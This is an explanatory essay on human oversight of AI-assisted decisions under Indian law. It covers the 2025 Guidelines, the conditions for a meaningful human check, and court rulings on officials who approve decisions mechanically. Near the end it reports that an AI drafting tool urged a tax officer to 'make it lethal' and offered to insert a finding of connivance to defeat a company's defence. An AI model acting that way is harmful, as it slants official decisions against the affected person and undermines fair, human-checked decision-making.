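# Human oversight of AI in Indian law: what an effective legal requirement would contain

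## India's AI rules in December 2026 and the gap on human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means arrangements that let identified people understand, check, correct or stop an AI system's outputs or actions. Some countries require it by statute, but India has no AI statute. In late 2025 the Indian government held that the country did not need one. It changed its position during 2026. By early December, the consultation paper that should have started the process was a month late. Whether an Indian bank, hospital or welfare office must have a person check its software's recommendations therefore depends on general laws, sector-specific rules and non-binding documents.

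The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), drafted by a committee for the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), define an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. An AI-assisted decision is one that an organisation makes about a person using an AI system's output, such as a credit score or a fraud flag on a welfare claim. The output may determine the decision alone or be one of several things the organisation considers.

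The provider is the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its work. The affected person is whoever the decision is about. If a bank buys a scoring model from a software company and refuses a loan because of the score, the software company is the provider, the bank is the deployer and the applicant is the affected person. A government department can be a deployer too. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is both provider and deployer.

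Indian statutes do not clearly define these roles. The main law on digital services is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), and its central category is the "intermediary", someone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of another person. Telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes are intermediaries. A bank that scores its own loan applicants does not fit the category well because it handles those records for itself. The committee recommended amending the Act to clarify what AI developers, deployers and users must each do.

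### What each kind of Indian rule can compel

Indian authorities have issued many documents about AI, and their legal force varies widely. AZB & Partners' *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), a list the law firm keeps updated, marks each one as in force, advisory, draft or expected. The table sorts the main kinds of document.

| Instrument | Who makes it | What it can compel | Example bearing on AI |
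|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Parliament | Both Houses, with the President's assent | Duties on public and private bodies alike, with penalties, new regulators and rights of appeal | No Act on AI itself; the IT Act applies to some uses |
| Rules under an Act | A ministry, within the powers the Act gives it | Duties on those the Act covers, and nothing beyond the Act's scope | The IT Rules on synthetic content, February 2026 |
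| A regulator's regulations and directions | A body such as the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), under its own statute | Duties on the firms it supervises | SEBI's amendments of February 2025 |
| Advisory or guidance | A ministry or regulator | Nothing by itself, though it can signal how the authority reads existing law | MeitY's AI advisory, March 2024 |
| Voluntary guidelines | A ministry, often through a committee | Nothing | The AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 |

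The sanction for breaking rules under the IT Act is indirect. Section 79 of the Act protects an intermediary from liability for unlawful material that other people put on its service, an immunity known as safe harbour. This protection has conditions, many of which MeitY sets out in rules. A platform that ignores the rules risks losing the immunity and then facing legal action over what its users posted.

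MeitY used this power for AI in February 2026, when it amended the IT Rules to cover "synthetically generated information". The term means audio, images and video that someone has created or altered by computer and that a viewer would probably take for a real person or event. Platforms must label such material. Large social media companies must also ask uploaders to declare it and check the declarations by technical means. Platforms must take down unlawful content within three hours of a government or court direction, and the limit is two hours for some sensitive material, including deepfakes. These rules concern deceptive media, so they do not cover decisions based on a credit score or a flag against a ration card.

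SEBI's amendments come closer to requiring human oversight. Since February 2025, the securities firms SEBI regulates have been responsible for the consequences of any AI output they rely on, and liable to investors for them, whether they built the tool or bought it. This gives firms a reason to check the output but lets them decide whether a person does the checking.

Advisories are far weaker, and MeitY revised one within two weeks in March 2024. On 1 March, the ministry told AI companies that they needed government permission before releasing "unreliable" models. Industry objected loudly, and on 15 March the ministry issued a replacement that dropped the permission requirement and kept milder requests, such as labels warning users that AI output may be wrong. In the opinion article *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) concludes from this episode that a single ministry can issue rules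 without a vote in Parliament and withdraw them just as easily.

The lesson applies more to advisories than to formal rules. MeitY published its first draft of the synthetic-content rules on 22 October 2025 and brought the final version into force on 20 February 2026, so that change took four months, compared with two weeks for the advisory. Still, by 21 April the ministry had proposed altering the new labelling duty, then two months old. Such frequent changes would weaken a duty of human oversight more than most duties. To comply, a deployer has to recruit people, train them and give them time to look at cases, and few organisations will pay for this if the requirement may be gone by the next quarter. An Act takes longer to make, and only Parliament can repeal it.

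The same 2026 draft would also require intermediaries to comply with MeitY's written advisories, directions and guidelines or risk losing their safe harbour. Public comments closed on 7 May, and AZB & Partners still listed the proposal as a draft on 1 July. If MeitY adopts it, the ministry could effectively bind platforms by issuing an advisory, and could still withdraw that advisory a fortnight later. The requirement would not cover deployers that are not intermediaries.

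### What the 2025 Guidelines contain on human oversight

The Guidelines are the closest India has to a general AI policy. A subcommittee published a draft in January 2025, which drew more than 2,500 submissions. MeitY then set up a drafting committee under Professor Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and released the final text on 5 November 2025. IT Secretary S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, said at the launch that the focus remained on "using existing legislation wherever possible", according to *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025), a release from the government's Press Information Bureau.

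The committee based the Guidelines on seven principles, or sutras, adapted from a report for the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the banking regulator. Under the sutra "People First", humans should "as far as possible" have final control over AI systems, and the committee called human oversight essential to accountability. Another sutra, "Innovation over Restraint", gives responsible innovation priority over caution when other things are equal.

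The committee was more specific in a later passage on losing control of AI systems. It recommended human-in-the-loop mechanisms, "where appropriate", at "critical decision points", so that people can review, override or supplement an output before it causes harm. (Strictly, human in the loop means that a person must approve each output before it takes effect.) The committee said that direct human oversight is ineffective in high-speed algorithmic trading because the systems move too fast, and it suggested circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in constraints for such cases. Its formal recommendation was to require human oversight and other safeguards against loss of control, especially in sensitive sectors involving critical infrastructure.

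The recommendation is reasonable enough as policy, but as a legal duty it would require almost nothing specific. The committee did not settle which decision points are critical or who decides this. It also did not set out what an overseer (the person assigned to check, override or stop the system) must know, or how much time that person needs. The recommendation uses the word "require" but does not name anyone who would have to comply.

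The committee's one recommendation on human oversight concerns loss of control, which it described as something that could disrupt public order and safety. The recommendation does not cover bias and discrimination, which the committee listed as a separate risk, with the example of someone losing a job because of inaccurate data. Yet most AI-assisted decisions that go wrong for an ordinary person involve no loss of control in that sense, because the software runs as installed but gets something wrong about the person.

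The drafting is loose in other places too. The glossary defines "human in the loop" as involving human expertise during training and deployment to improve a system's performance and reliability. An organisation could follow this engineering practice without ever letting a person overturn a decision. The closing checklist for industry covers legal compliance, voluntary measures, grievance channels, transparency reports and technical tools, but not human oversight, so a company could complete it without appointing an overseer.

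The committee was franker about the public sector. It wrote that officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases, manage the risks or oversee responsible deployment, and it recommended training them. Many of the people who would have to oversee AI in government are these same officials.

The Guidelines are voluntary. The committee described voluntary measures as "not legally binding", though it expected regulators to make some of them mandatory as the industry matures. It also concluded that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks, and that a separate AI law was not needed "at this stage". Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, repeated that conclusion to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 19 December 2025. The Press Information Bureau published his statement as *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment*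 (2025). The headline presents the Guidelines as forbidding the unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems, but the text states that they create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies, and that they rely on existing laws. Because the Guidelines are voluntary, any ban would have to come from those laws, and the statement cited no provision in them that requires a human check.

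### The change of position in 2026

The government's stated position changed within seven months. On 3 July 2026, Krishnan told reporters at a cybersecurity event in Delhi that existing law had been adequate for the government's initial concerns, which ministries had addressed by making new rules under old Acts. Krishnan then said, "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). Krishnan said the conversation about this had begun, but gave no timetable.

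Officials were already concerned about cybersecurity by then. In May, SEBI had warned securities firms about AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, naming Anthropic's Mythos model. The national computer emergency team had also published advice on defending against AI-assisted attacks.

On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the government would publish a consultation paper within 30 days that would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). He added that a law alone could not regulate AI and that India needed a "techno-legal approach", the government's phrase for building legal requirements into the design of the technology. *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (IANS, 2026), a news agency report of the same speech,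 says he stressed safety and deepfakes and expected industry to take the main responsibility for the risks. It also quotes him as saying "I will request the department" to produce the paper, which suggests that the drafting had not got far.

On 23 October, at a conference in New Delhi, Vaishnaw went further, saying that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reports that he also said human oversight should extend across AI systems and the ways people use them. He named banking, finance and insurance among the sectors adopting AI quickly, but set out no draft obligations for them and did not explain what had changed since December. The deadline was also less definite, now "the coming weeks". The Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), in an article whose title translates as *Law soon to regulate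 artificial intelligence*, gave the same timetable and also described the consultations as a step towards legislation.

The consultation paper was first promised within thirty days, and that period ended on 7 November. The paper had still not appeared on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to the headline of Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper reported the delay in the context of worldwide concern about AI and encryption. A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

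The delay is understandable if the paper is mainly about advanced models and security. It makes less sense for oversight of everyday decisions, because a code-breaking model does not change what a bank or a pension office should do before it refuses somebody. In 2026 Krishnan talked about cyber threats and Vaishnaw talked about safety and deepfakes, which gives some reason to think that security will dominate. Vaishnaw's remark of 23 October is the clearest sign that the law will include human oversight at all, but he gave no detail.

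### The missing duty

Pattanaik uses a case from the southern state of Telangana to show what can happen when no law requires an official to check a computer's match. A state system called Samagra Vedika confused a dead rickshaw puller with a man of a similar name who owned a car. Officials accepted the match, and the rickshaw puller's widow, in Hyderabad, lost her family's subsidised rice. Thousands of other families lost their rations through the same system and had to prove their poverty to get them back.

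The AI-specific rules made since then would not help her. The deployer here is a government department that distributes rations, not a social media platform or a securities firm. Pattanaik observes that almost all of India's AI rulemaking is aimed at platforms and private companies. The RBI's guidance covers only the institutions the RBI supervises. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 governs the personal data used in a decision but does not require a person to check the result. Individual members of Parliament have proposed AI bills, but none is law. Courts do expect a public official to consider the relevant material before deciding, but judges developed that general principle for human decision-makers, and a family usually has to go to court to enforce it.

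No general Indian statute lays down when a person must check an AI-assisted decision, or how.

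## What separates a meaningful human check from a nominal one

Officials were already involved in the Telangana ration case, and they accepted the false match that deprived the widow of her rice. A statute that only required officials to look at every match would probably not have helped her, because an official can look at a match and have no way to tell that it is wrong.

A human check is nominal if it exists on paper but could not change the outcome in practice. It is meaningful if the person has the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, similarly asks whether a person can really influence a decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it.

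Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight is deliberate. An organisation has to give someone the job, train them and fit the work into its procedures, so a clerk who happens to notice an odd result is not an overseer. They also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which counting signatures does not measure.

### Where the person stands

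Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch. Suppose a state's software flags ration cards for cancellation. If each card stays valid until an official confirms the flag, the official is in the loop. If the software cancels cards by itself and an official has two days to block each cancellation, the official is on the loop. When the official fails to act because of illness, workload or carelessness, the family keeps its rice under the first arrangement but loses it under the second.

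"Human in command" refers to an earlier decision about whether to use the software at all and within what limits. The department might let the software flag cards but never cancel them, or forbid matching people by name alone.

| Form of oversight | If the person does nothing | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop: approval of each output | The output has no effect | A mistake in a single case, before it harms anyone | Mistakes in cases that never reach the person; unfair patterns across many cases |
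| On the loop: live monitoring | The output takes effect | A visible malfunction, or a bad output that someone spots in time | Harm that happens faster than a person can react; mistakes that look normal |
| On the loop: periodic review of records | The output takes effect | Repetition of a mistake; continuing unfairness between groups | Harm to the people already in the records |
| In command: decisions on use and limits | The system runs within the existing limits | A whole type of harm, by ruling out a use | Individual mistakes within the permitted use |

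An official who approves refusals one at a time cannot see whether the software refuses widows twice as often as other applicants. Gaube and colleagues therefore want several layers of oversight. Frontline overseers handle individual outputs, other staff study the results in aggregate and can retrain or redesign the system, and compliance officers enforce legal and contractual duties. A deployer that appoints only frontline checkers has nobody in a position to notice such a disparity.

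Baum and Laux would not count approval as oversight, because they see a person whose approval the process needs as part of that process, while an overseer stands outside it, ready to step in. They rightly point out that someone who clicks "approve" without any judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing, so a law can require a human in the loop without providing any protection. Still, an official who must approve each cancellation, and who really can refuse, does what an oversight law is meant to secure. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that the roles conflict, because the official who has to clear the queue is also supposed to slow it down.

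The phrase "human in the loop" is poorly suited to a statute because it comes from several fields that used it differently. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), in aviation it meant a user who prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning people whose responses help to train a model. The India AI Governance Guidelines mix these senses. Their glossary is closest to the machine-learning sense, while their recommendation about "critical decision points" is closer to the other two.

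### Safeguards that people confuse with oversight

Explainability means people can find out how a system reached its output. This can help an overseer, but a clerk who understands why the software cancelled a card may still have no power to restore it. Explanations can also mislead. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments. When the software gave them a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices became less accurate.

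Human review that happens after a decision, and only when the affected person asks for it, does nothing for someone who does not know there is anything to contest. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes MIDAS, a system that Michigan used to find fraud in unemployment benefits. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor, and if nobody replied, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a human reviewer took part. The two sets of cases may have differed, so human review may not explain the whole gap, and a 44% error rate is still very high. But the chance to answer a questionnaire was clearly no substitute for a check before the system took the money.

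Supervision by a regulator is a separate activity. An RBI inspector may examine how a bank manages its scoring model, but does not read an applicant's file before the bank refuses the loan.

Legal accountability determines who answers for a bad outcome. SEBI's 2025 amendments do this for securities firms without requiring anyone to check the AI's output. An organisation can also blame a person who never had any control, whom Crootof and colleagues call a "liability sponge". According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, so punishing that person may not fix the cause.

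### What the person is there to do

Lawmakers who want a person involved rarely state that person's purpose. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes. The person may correct mistakes, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons for the decision, or protect the dignity of the people it affects. The person may also be there to carry the liability, show that somebody has done something about automation, slow the process down, preserve a human job, or help others use the system.

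The powers a person needs when overseeing an AI system depend on why they are there. Someone who corrects mistakes must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand the decision but need not be able to change it, and someone who is there only to bear legal liability just has to be present.

Correction also involves more than fixing wrong data, because an output may be sound in general but wrong for one person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of software that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses transfusions should adjust the estimate.

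The Guidelines are mainly concerned with a human taking over in a breakdown, which requires a stop control. The widow in Hyderabad needed someone to correct a mistake, which requires access to records and the power to restore a ration card. If an Indian statute required "human oversight" without naming its purpose, deployers could choose the purpose that cost them least.

### Four conditions, and what fails without each

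*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the most useful account of oversight meant to correct mistakes and reduce risk. It argues that overseers are effective only if they can change what happens (causal power), know enough to see when they should (epistemic access), can act on that judgement (self-control), and want to do the job properly (fitting intentions).

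*Causal power.* An official who knows that a match is wrong cannot stop the family from losing its rations if the software has no way to reject the match. Sterz and colleagues also warn about "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, which only seem to give the person influence. The EDPS describes a Polish algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories between 2014 and 2019. Employment advisers had formal authority to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Lack of power may also affect knowledge. In the experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the drone crash that followed, than those who had one.

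*Epistemic access.* The overseer needs enough knowledge, though not perfect knowledge, to recognise the risk and know what would reduce it. An official who has a working reject button but sees only a name and the words "owns a car" can only guess when to reject. Sterz and colleagues stress that knowing what went into a system can matter as much as understanding what came out. In Telangana, the fault was in how records were matched, so explaining the rule that car owners lose their rations would not have exposed it. Epistemic access also requires competence. The EDPS reports that judges and police officers in Spain's Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret scores from a tool that predicts severe violence by a partner.

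*Self-control* covers the overseer's attention as well as their freedom to act. An overseer with all the necessary powers and records may still miss an error because the work is too dull for anyone to concentrate on. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators faulted her distraction but also found that Uber had not done enough to detect or prevent it. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends that employers help prevent such lapses by giving overseers stimulating tasks and autonomy.

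A meaningful check requires fitting intentions, because an official who can find and fix mistakes may still have good reason not to. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS says many processed them without proper review, under performance targets that favoured volume over accuracy. In an EU experiment, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow an AI system designed to reduce bias than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A statute can forbid targets that reward officials for agreeing with the machine, even though it cannot inspect their motives.

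Sterz and colleagues reached these conditions by argument, and they concede that words like "sufficient" are vague. Experiments would have to measure how often people who meet all the conditions catch errors. The conditions are better for identifying checks that are bound to fail, and they can already be used this way to assess a workload that a department proposes.

### Forty-eight seconds a file

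An officer who has to check 600 flagged ration files in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each file if they take no breaks.

Forty-eight seconds would be plenty for some tasks. The EDPS notes that a person needs less time to confirm that a photograph shows somebody driving than to judge whether the driver has broken the law. Deciding whether two records with similar names belong to the same man is closer to the second task. In 48 seconds the officer can read the flag and perhaps a summary, but cannot compare addresses in two databases or phone the family. The officer therefore lacks epistemic access from the start, and loses self-control some time in the afternoon, after several hundred almost identical screens.

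A working reject button gives the officer little causal power if using it takes too long. Suppose that each rejection needs a note that takes five minutes to write, and that one flag in ten is wrong. Rejecting all 60 wrong flags would take five hours and leave 18 seconds to read each of the 600 files. Even an officer with good intentions will learn that accepting flags is the only way to finish.

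If the load is cut to 40 files, the officer has 12 minutes for each, which is enough time to concentrate and write notes. But if the screen still shows only a name and a score, the officer is limited to the same data that led to the software's error. With access to the original records (the ration application, the vehicle registration), the officer can see that the car owner lives at another address. The same records would be almost useless to an officer with 600 files, who has no time to open them.

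A rule that penalises overrides can undo all of this. If officers who reject many flags lose a bonus or have to defend themselves to a superior, even an officer with 40 files and full records has a reason to ignore errors. Sterz and colleagues suggest that even a duty to file a report after each override may deter people who fear they could not justify it. Yet somebody has to record overrides, and the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for organisations to log and analyse all of them. If rejecting a flag needs an explanation and accepting it needs none, acceptance is the safer choice for the officer. Requiring a short reason for either decision would remove that difference, though it would also take time.

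All this costs money. At 12 minutes a file, the original 600 files need 15 officers. A department with only one officer could check a sample of 40, but the other 560 families would depend on the software alone. The department could instead flag fewer cards, or leave each card valid until an officer has checked it. The same EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift, and says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until its makers have fixed it.

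### Three hard cases

A credit bureau's software gives an applicant a low score, and a loan officer at a bank signs the refusal. The bureau can say that the bank made the decision. The officer's review was a meaningful check if the officer could have approved the loan after looking at the applicant's circumstances. If the bank never departs from the score, the signature is nominal, and the last useful place for a check was at the bureau, before it sent out the score. The EU's highest court similarly held in the SCHUFA case that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. The EDPS would have deployers presume that a system is deciding by itself wherever staff rely heavily on its recommendations. That seems a sensible default, since a bank knows much better than an applicant how often its officers depart from the score.

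An overseer who studies the file properly and agrees with the system has made a meaningful check, even though the outcome is the same as if nobody had looked, because the overseer would have stopped a wrong output. Baum and Laux make this point about a monitor who watches carefully and decides not to intervene. Such a check is hard to prove, because the log looks the same whether the overseer studied the file or simply clicked to accept. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. If the system was right in exactly those cases, that would be excellent oversight, but the officers might equally have been accepting almost everything without checking, and the rate alone can't distinguish the two. A legal quota of overrides would be a bad solution, because officers would overturn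 correct outputs to meet it.

An overseer who may reject an output but not halt the system is harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues think the necessary power depends on the setting. A person overseeing a factory robot that works beside people may need a stop button, while for a tool that assesses university applications, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard an output and report problems to the provider. A ration officer who rejects a wrong flag protects that family, so the check is meaningful in that case. But if a faulty matching rule is producing the same mistake for every other officer, rejecting one file at a time won't stop it. Somebody must be able to stop the system, and the officer needs a quick way to reach that person. The EDPS checklist goes further and gives overseers themselves "stop-the-line" authority, which lets them pause the whole system when they suspect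 a systemic fault, without risk of reprisal. In a ration office, the pause would have to suspend cancellations without interrupting the distribution of rice.

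## What Indian courts already require of an official who signs a decision

When a statute gives a decision to a particular official, that official must actually consider the relevant material before deciding. Indian courts call this application of mind, and they were setting aside decisions made without it long before officials had AI. Someone harmed by a decision can ask a High Court to quash it on the ground that the official merely signed it. The court then examines how the official reached the decision, and usually leaves the authority to work out the right answer.

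### Whose decision it has to be

An official must not let somebody else dictate a decision. The leading case on dictation is the Supreme Court of India's *Commissioner of Police, Bombay v. Gordhandas Bhanji* (1951). Bombay's police commissioner had allowed Bhanji to build a cinema, then wrote to say that the permission was cancelled. The rules gave the power to cancel to the Commissioner, but he was passing on an instruction from the state government, so the Court held that he had made no decision of his own. The Court also refused to let him explain afterwards what he had meant, because the public must be able to rely on an order as written. An office rule that staff must follow a score would put them in the Commissioner's position, as would the Polish managers' ban on overriding the job-seeker algorithm.

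Officials also cannot delegate a discretion unless the statute allows it. In Sahni Silk Mills v Employees' State Insurance Corporation (1994), the law let the Corporation delegate its power to penalise employers who paid contributions late. The Supreme Court held that the Corporation's director general could not delegate it further to officers he chose. Delegation clauses usually name officers or authorities, and a computer program is neither.

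Where the law requires a hearing, the person who holds it must also decide the case. In Gullapalli Nageswara Rao v Andhra Pradesh State Road Transport Corporation (1959), a senior civil servant heard private bus operators object to the nationalisation of their routes, and the chief minister then decided. The Supreme Court thought this made the hearing pointless. A pension office would have the same problem if a clerk interviewed the applicant and software decided from data fields that left out most of what she said.

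Finally, the official must give reasons. In Siemens Engineering v Union of India (1976), the Supreme Court held that authorities acting in a quasi-judicial role (deciding people's rights much as a court would) must give real reasons, not a pretence of them. In Kranti Associates v Masood Ahmed Khan (2010), it extended this to administrative decisions that harm someone, and rejected "rubber-stamp reasons". Written reasons used to be fair evidence that an officer had thought about the case, because the officer couldn't write them otherwise. A language model can now write fluent reasons about a particular case in seconds, so they are much weaker evidence.

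### The Commissioner who wrote "Yes"

Indian tax law often requires one officer to approve what another has drafted. The approving officer is a human in the loop, except that the draft comes from a colleague rather than an AI system.

In the Supreme Court of India's *Chhugamal Rajpal v. S.P. Chaliha And Others* (1971), a tax officer wanted to reopen a firm's 1960–61 assessment. Because more than four years had passed, the Commissioner of Income Tax first had to be satisfied from the officer's recorded reasons that reopening was justified. The officer reported that some of the firm's lenders appeared to be fronts and that the loans needed investigation. The Commissioner wrote "Yes" in the part of the form on whether he was satisfied, and signed it.

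The Court called for the records and held that the Commissioner had "mechanically accorded permission". Both the single word and the report above it counted against him. The report mentioned official letters about the lenders without giving the facts in them, and concluded only that somebody should investigate. The judges thought that a Commissioner who had read it carefully could never have agreed. His signature is dated 13 days after the officer's, so he probably had time to read it. The Court quashed the notice and awarded the firm its costs.

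### Eighty-five tax files in a day

Under section 153D of the Income-tax Act, 1961, an officer below the rank of Joint Commissioner could not issue an assessment that followed a tax raid without a Joint Commissioner's prior approval for each tax year. (A new Act replaced the 1961 Act in April 2026.) Drafts often reached the Joint Commissioner in bulk in the last days of December, just before the legal deadline.

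Taxpayers challenged these approvals and won in the High Courts of Allahabad (Justice Agarwal, 2022, *The Pr. Commissioner Of Income Tax And Another vs Sapna Gupta*), Orissa (Chief Justice Muralidhar, 2023, *Acit vs M/S. Serajuddin & Co. Kolkata*) and Delhi (Justice Kaurav, 2024, *Pr. Commissioner of Income Tax -15 versus Shiv Kumar Nayyar*). ABCAUS's *Over 30 approvals u/s 153D granted within minutes* (2025) describes a similar judgment from Bombay.

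| High Court | What one officer approved | How quickly | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allahabad, 2022 | 85 cases | The same day | One letter listed all 85, with this taxpayer at number 21 |
| Orissa, 2023 | Seven years' assessments of one firm | About a day after the request, and a day before the deadline | The letter listed years and incomes but did not mention reading the drafts |
| Delhi, 2024 | 43 cases | The same day | One approval covered seven tax years, though the Act required approval for each |
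| Bombay, 2025 | More than 30 cases | Some within minutes | Drafts already carried the dates and numbers of approvals the officer had yet to give; one approval covered a year before the company existed |

Agarwal called it "humanly impossible" to go through the records of 85 cases in one day. An eight-hour day would allow less than six minutes for each of them, and about 11 minutes for each of the 43 cases in Delhi. Eleven minutes might be enough for a ration file, but not for seized papers and a taxpayer's replies to them. None of the courts set a minimum time per file. In *PCIT v. Siddarth Gupta*, an officer had approved 123 cases in a day, and in a case that Studycafe's *Delhi HC* summarises, another had approved 246 assessments by a single letter.

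The Orissa case is the most useful for AI because the number of files was not the problem. The officer had only seven orders to read, though they put the firm's income at about Rs 880 crore (8.8 billion rupees). Muralidhar wrote that an approving officer need not give elaborate reasons but must leave some indication of having examined the drafts, and that words such as "seen" or "approved" were not enough. He also relied on the department's own manual, which told officers to submit drafts "well in time". In the Bombay case, the approvals stated in identical words that the officer had read the records, but the court found that hard to believe because the drafts contained such obvious mistakes.

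The department argued in Delhi that the approving officer had been involved in the case from early on, and in Bombay that the officers had discussed the cases regularly. Neither court accepted that such involvement or discussion could replace considering the drafts. An agency might argue that its senior staff tested an AI system thoroughly before launch. Such testing is worth doing, but on the courts' reasoning it would not count as considering any particular person's case.

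In November 2023 the Supreme Court dismissed the department's petition against the Orissa ruling. A dismissal at that stage leaves the High Court's judgment standing but does not ordinarily make it a Supreme Court precedent.

### From a colleague's draft to a machine's output

The argument that an official who adopts an AI output unexamined has not applied their mind runs as follows:

1. A statute gives the decision to an official, and no law lets software make it instead.
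2. The official must consider the relevant material in each case before deciding.
3. An official who adopts an AI output without examining it has considered nothing but the output.
4. The output alone is not the relevant material.
5. The official has therefore not applied their mind, and a court can quash the decision.

The first premise depends on the statute, because Parliament can authorise a fully automatic decision, which leaves no official whose thinking a court could examine. The second is settled law, but a court may expect less under a provision vaguer than section 153D, which was unusually explicit in requiring approval for each year. The third depends on evidence and is usually the hardest to prove.

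The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, since a department could say that a well-tested score is itself good material. *Chhugamal Rajpal* suggests otherwise. The Commissioner had a report that the lenders appeared to be fronts, but not the facts behind that suspicion, and the Court held that he could not properly be satisfied on that basis. A bare risk score gives an official even less information than that report did. If the software also shows the records behind a flag, the official has something to consider, and the question becomes whether they considered it.

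The argument is in one respect stronger for AI than for the tax approvals. A junior officer had at least worked on the file when a Joint Commissioner signed a draft unread, whereas an official who signs a machine's output unread may be deciding a case that nobody has looked at.

Officials have always relied on other people's work, and the law does not require a minister to read every file. In Pradyat Kumar Bose v Chief Justice of Calcutta (1956), the Supreme Court held that an authority may depute a competent person to inquire and report, provided that it keeps the ultimate responsibility for the decision. Using AI is therefore not unlawful in itself, but the ruling does not protect an official who never examines the output. Muralidhar quotes the Supreme Court's ruling in Sahara India (2008), which held that a tax officer may not call in a special auditor merely to "pass on the buck". He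 also quotes Rajesh Kumar (2007), where the Court stressed that the approving officer could have reached a different opinion and corrected the first officer's mistake, which is close to the test for a meaningful check.

Still, the comparison with expert reports allows shallow checking. An expert normally gives reasons and can answer questions, while much software does neither. This suggests that an official should examine software output more closely, but the tax cases do not establish that. They require only some indication of thought, which an official could provide in two sensible sentences about the file. The courts have a good test for identifying an official who did nothing, but they have said much less about how carefully an official must check.

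Under the law of evidence, courts may also presume that officials have performed their duties properly, though the other side can rebut this. In Allahabad, the tax department similarly argued that a superior who approves an order has gone through it. Agarwal called the department's defence of the approval a fallacy, because the approval had to reflect application of mind to the facts.

But the taxpayers had strong evidence. The office that had granted the approvals supplied the Delhi figure of 43 in a right-to-information reply to Neetu Nayyar, whose own assessments were in the same batch. The Orissa taxpayer had the approval letter. Without such a document, the presumption would probably have favoured the department. The equivalent for AI would be a log of how long each file was open and how often the official disagreed with the AI, which an affected person could use only if someone had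 kept it.

### Judgments on AI in 2025 and 2026

Indian judges have applied some of this reasoning to AI, mostly after officials used chatbots to write orders. In October 2025, the Bombay High Court set aside a tax assessment of the company KMG Wires because the assessment cited court decisions that did not exist.

The most direct application came from the Punjab and Haryana High Court. According to ThePrint's *Punjab & Haryana HC scraps GST dept notice with AI handprints* (2026), an officer had used an AI tool to draft a goods and services tax (GST) notice against the company SRO India and uploaded the tool's suggestions to the portal with the notice. In one suggestion, the tool prompted the officer to "just say" that it should "make it lethal". Another was an offer to insert a finding of "knowledge and connivance inferred from facts", which would have helped defeat the company's likely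 defence. The state replied that the officer had uploaded the suggestions inadvertently, but this did not show whether anyone had examined the facts.

The court quashed the notice on 7 July 2026 (Taxo.online, *AI Has No Statutory Authority*, 2026). It held that the law required the officer to examine the facts and independently apply their mind, and it let the department start again on that basis. The court also observed that nobody had shown that the statute allowed officers to prepare such notices with AI, according to Kanoi's summary in *AI Tool Has No Legal Sanction to Prepare GST SCN* (2026). Read literally, that observation would rule out even careful AI-assisted drafting wherever a statute does not mention AI, which seems too broad.

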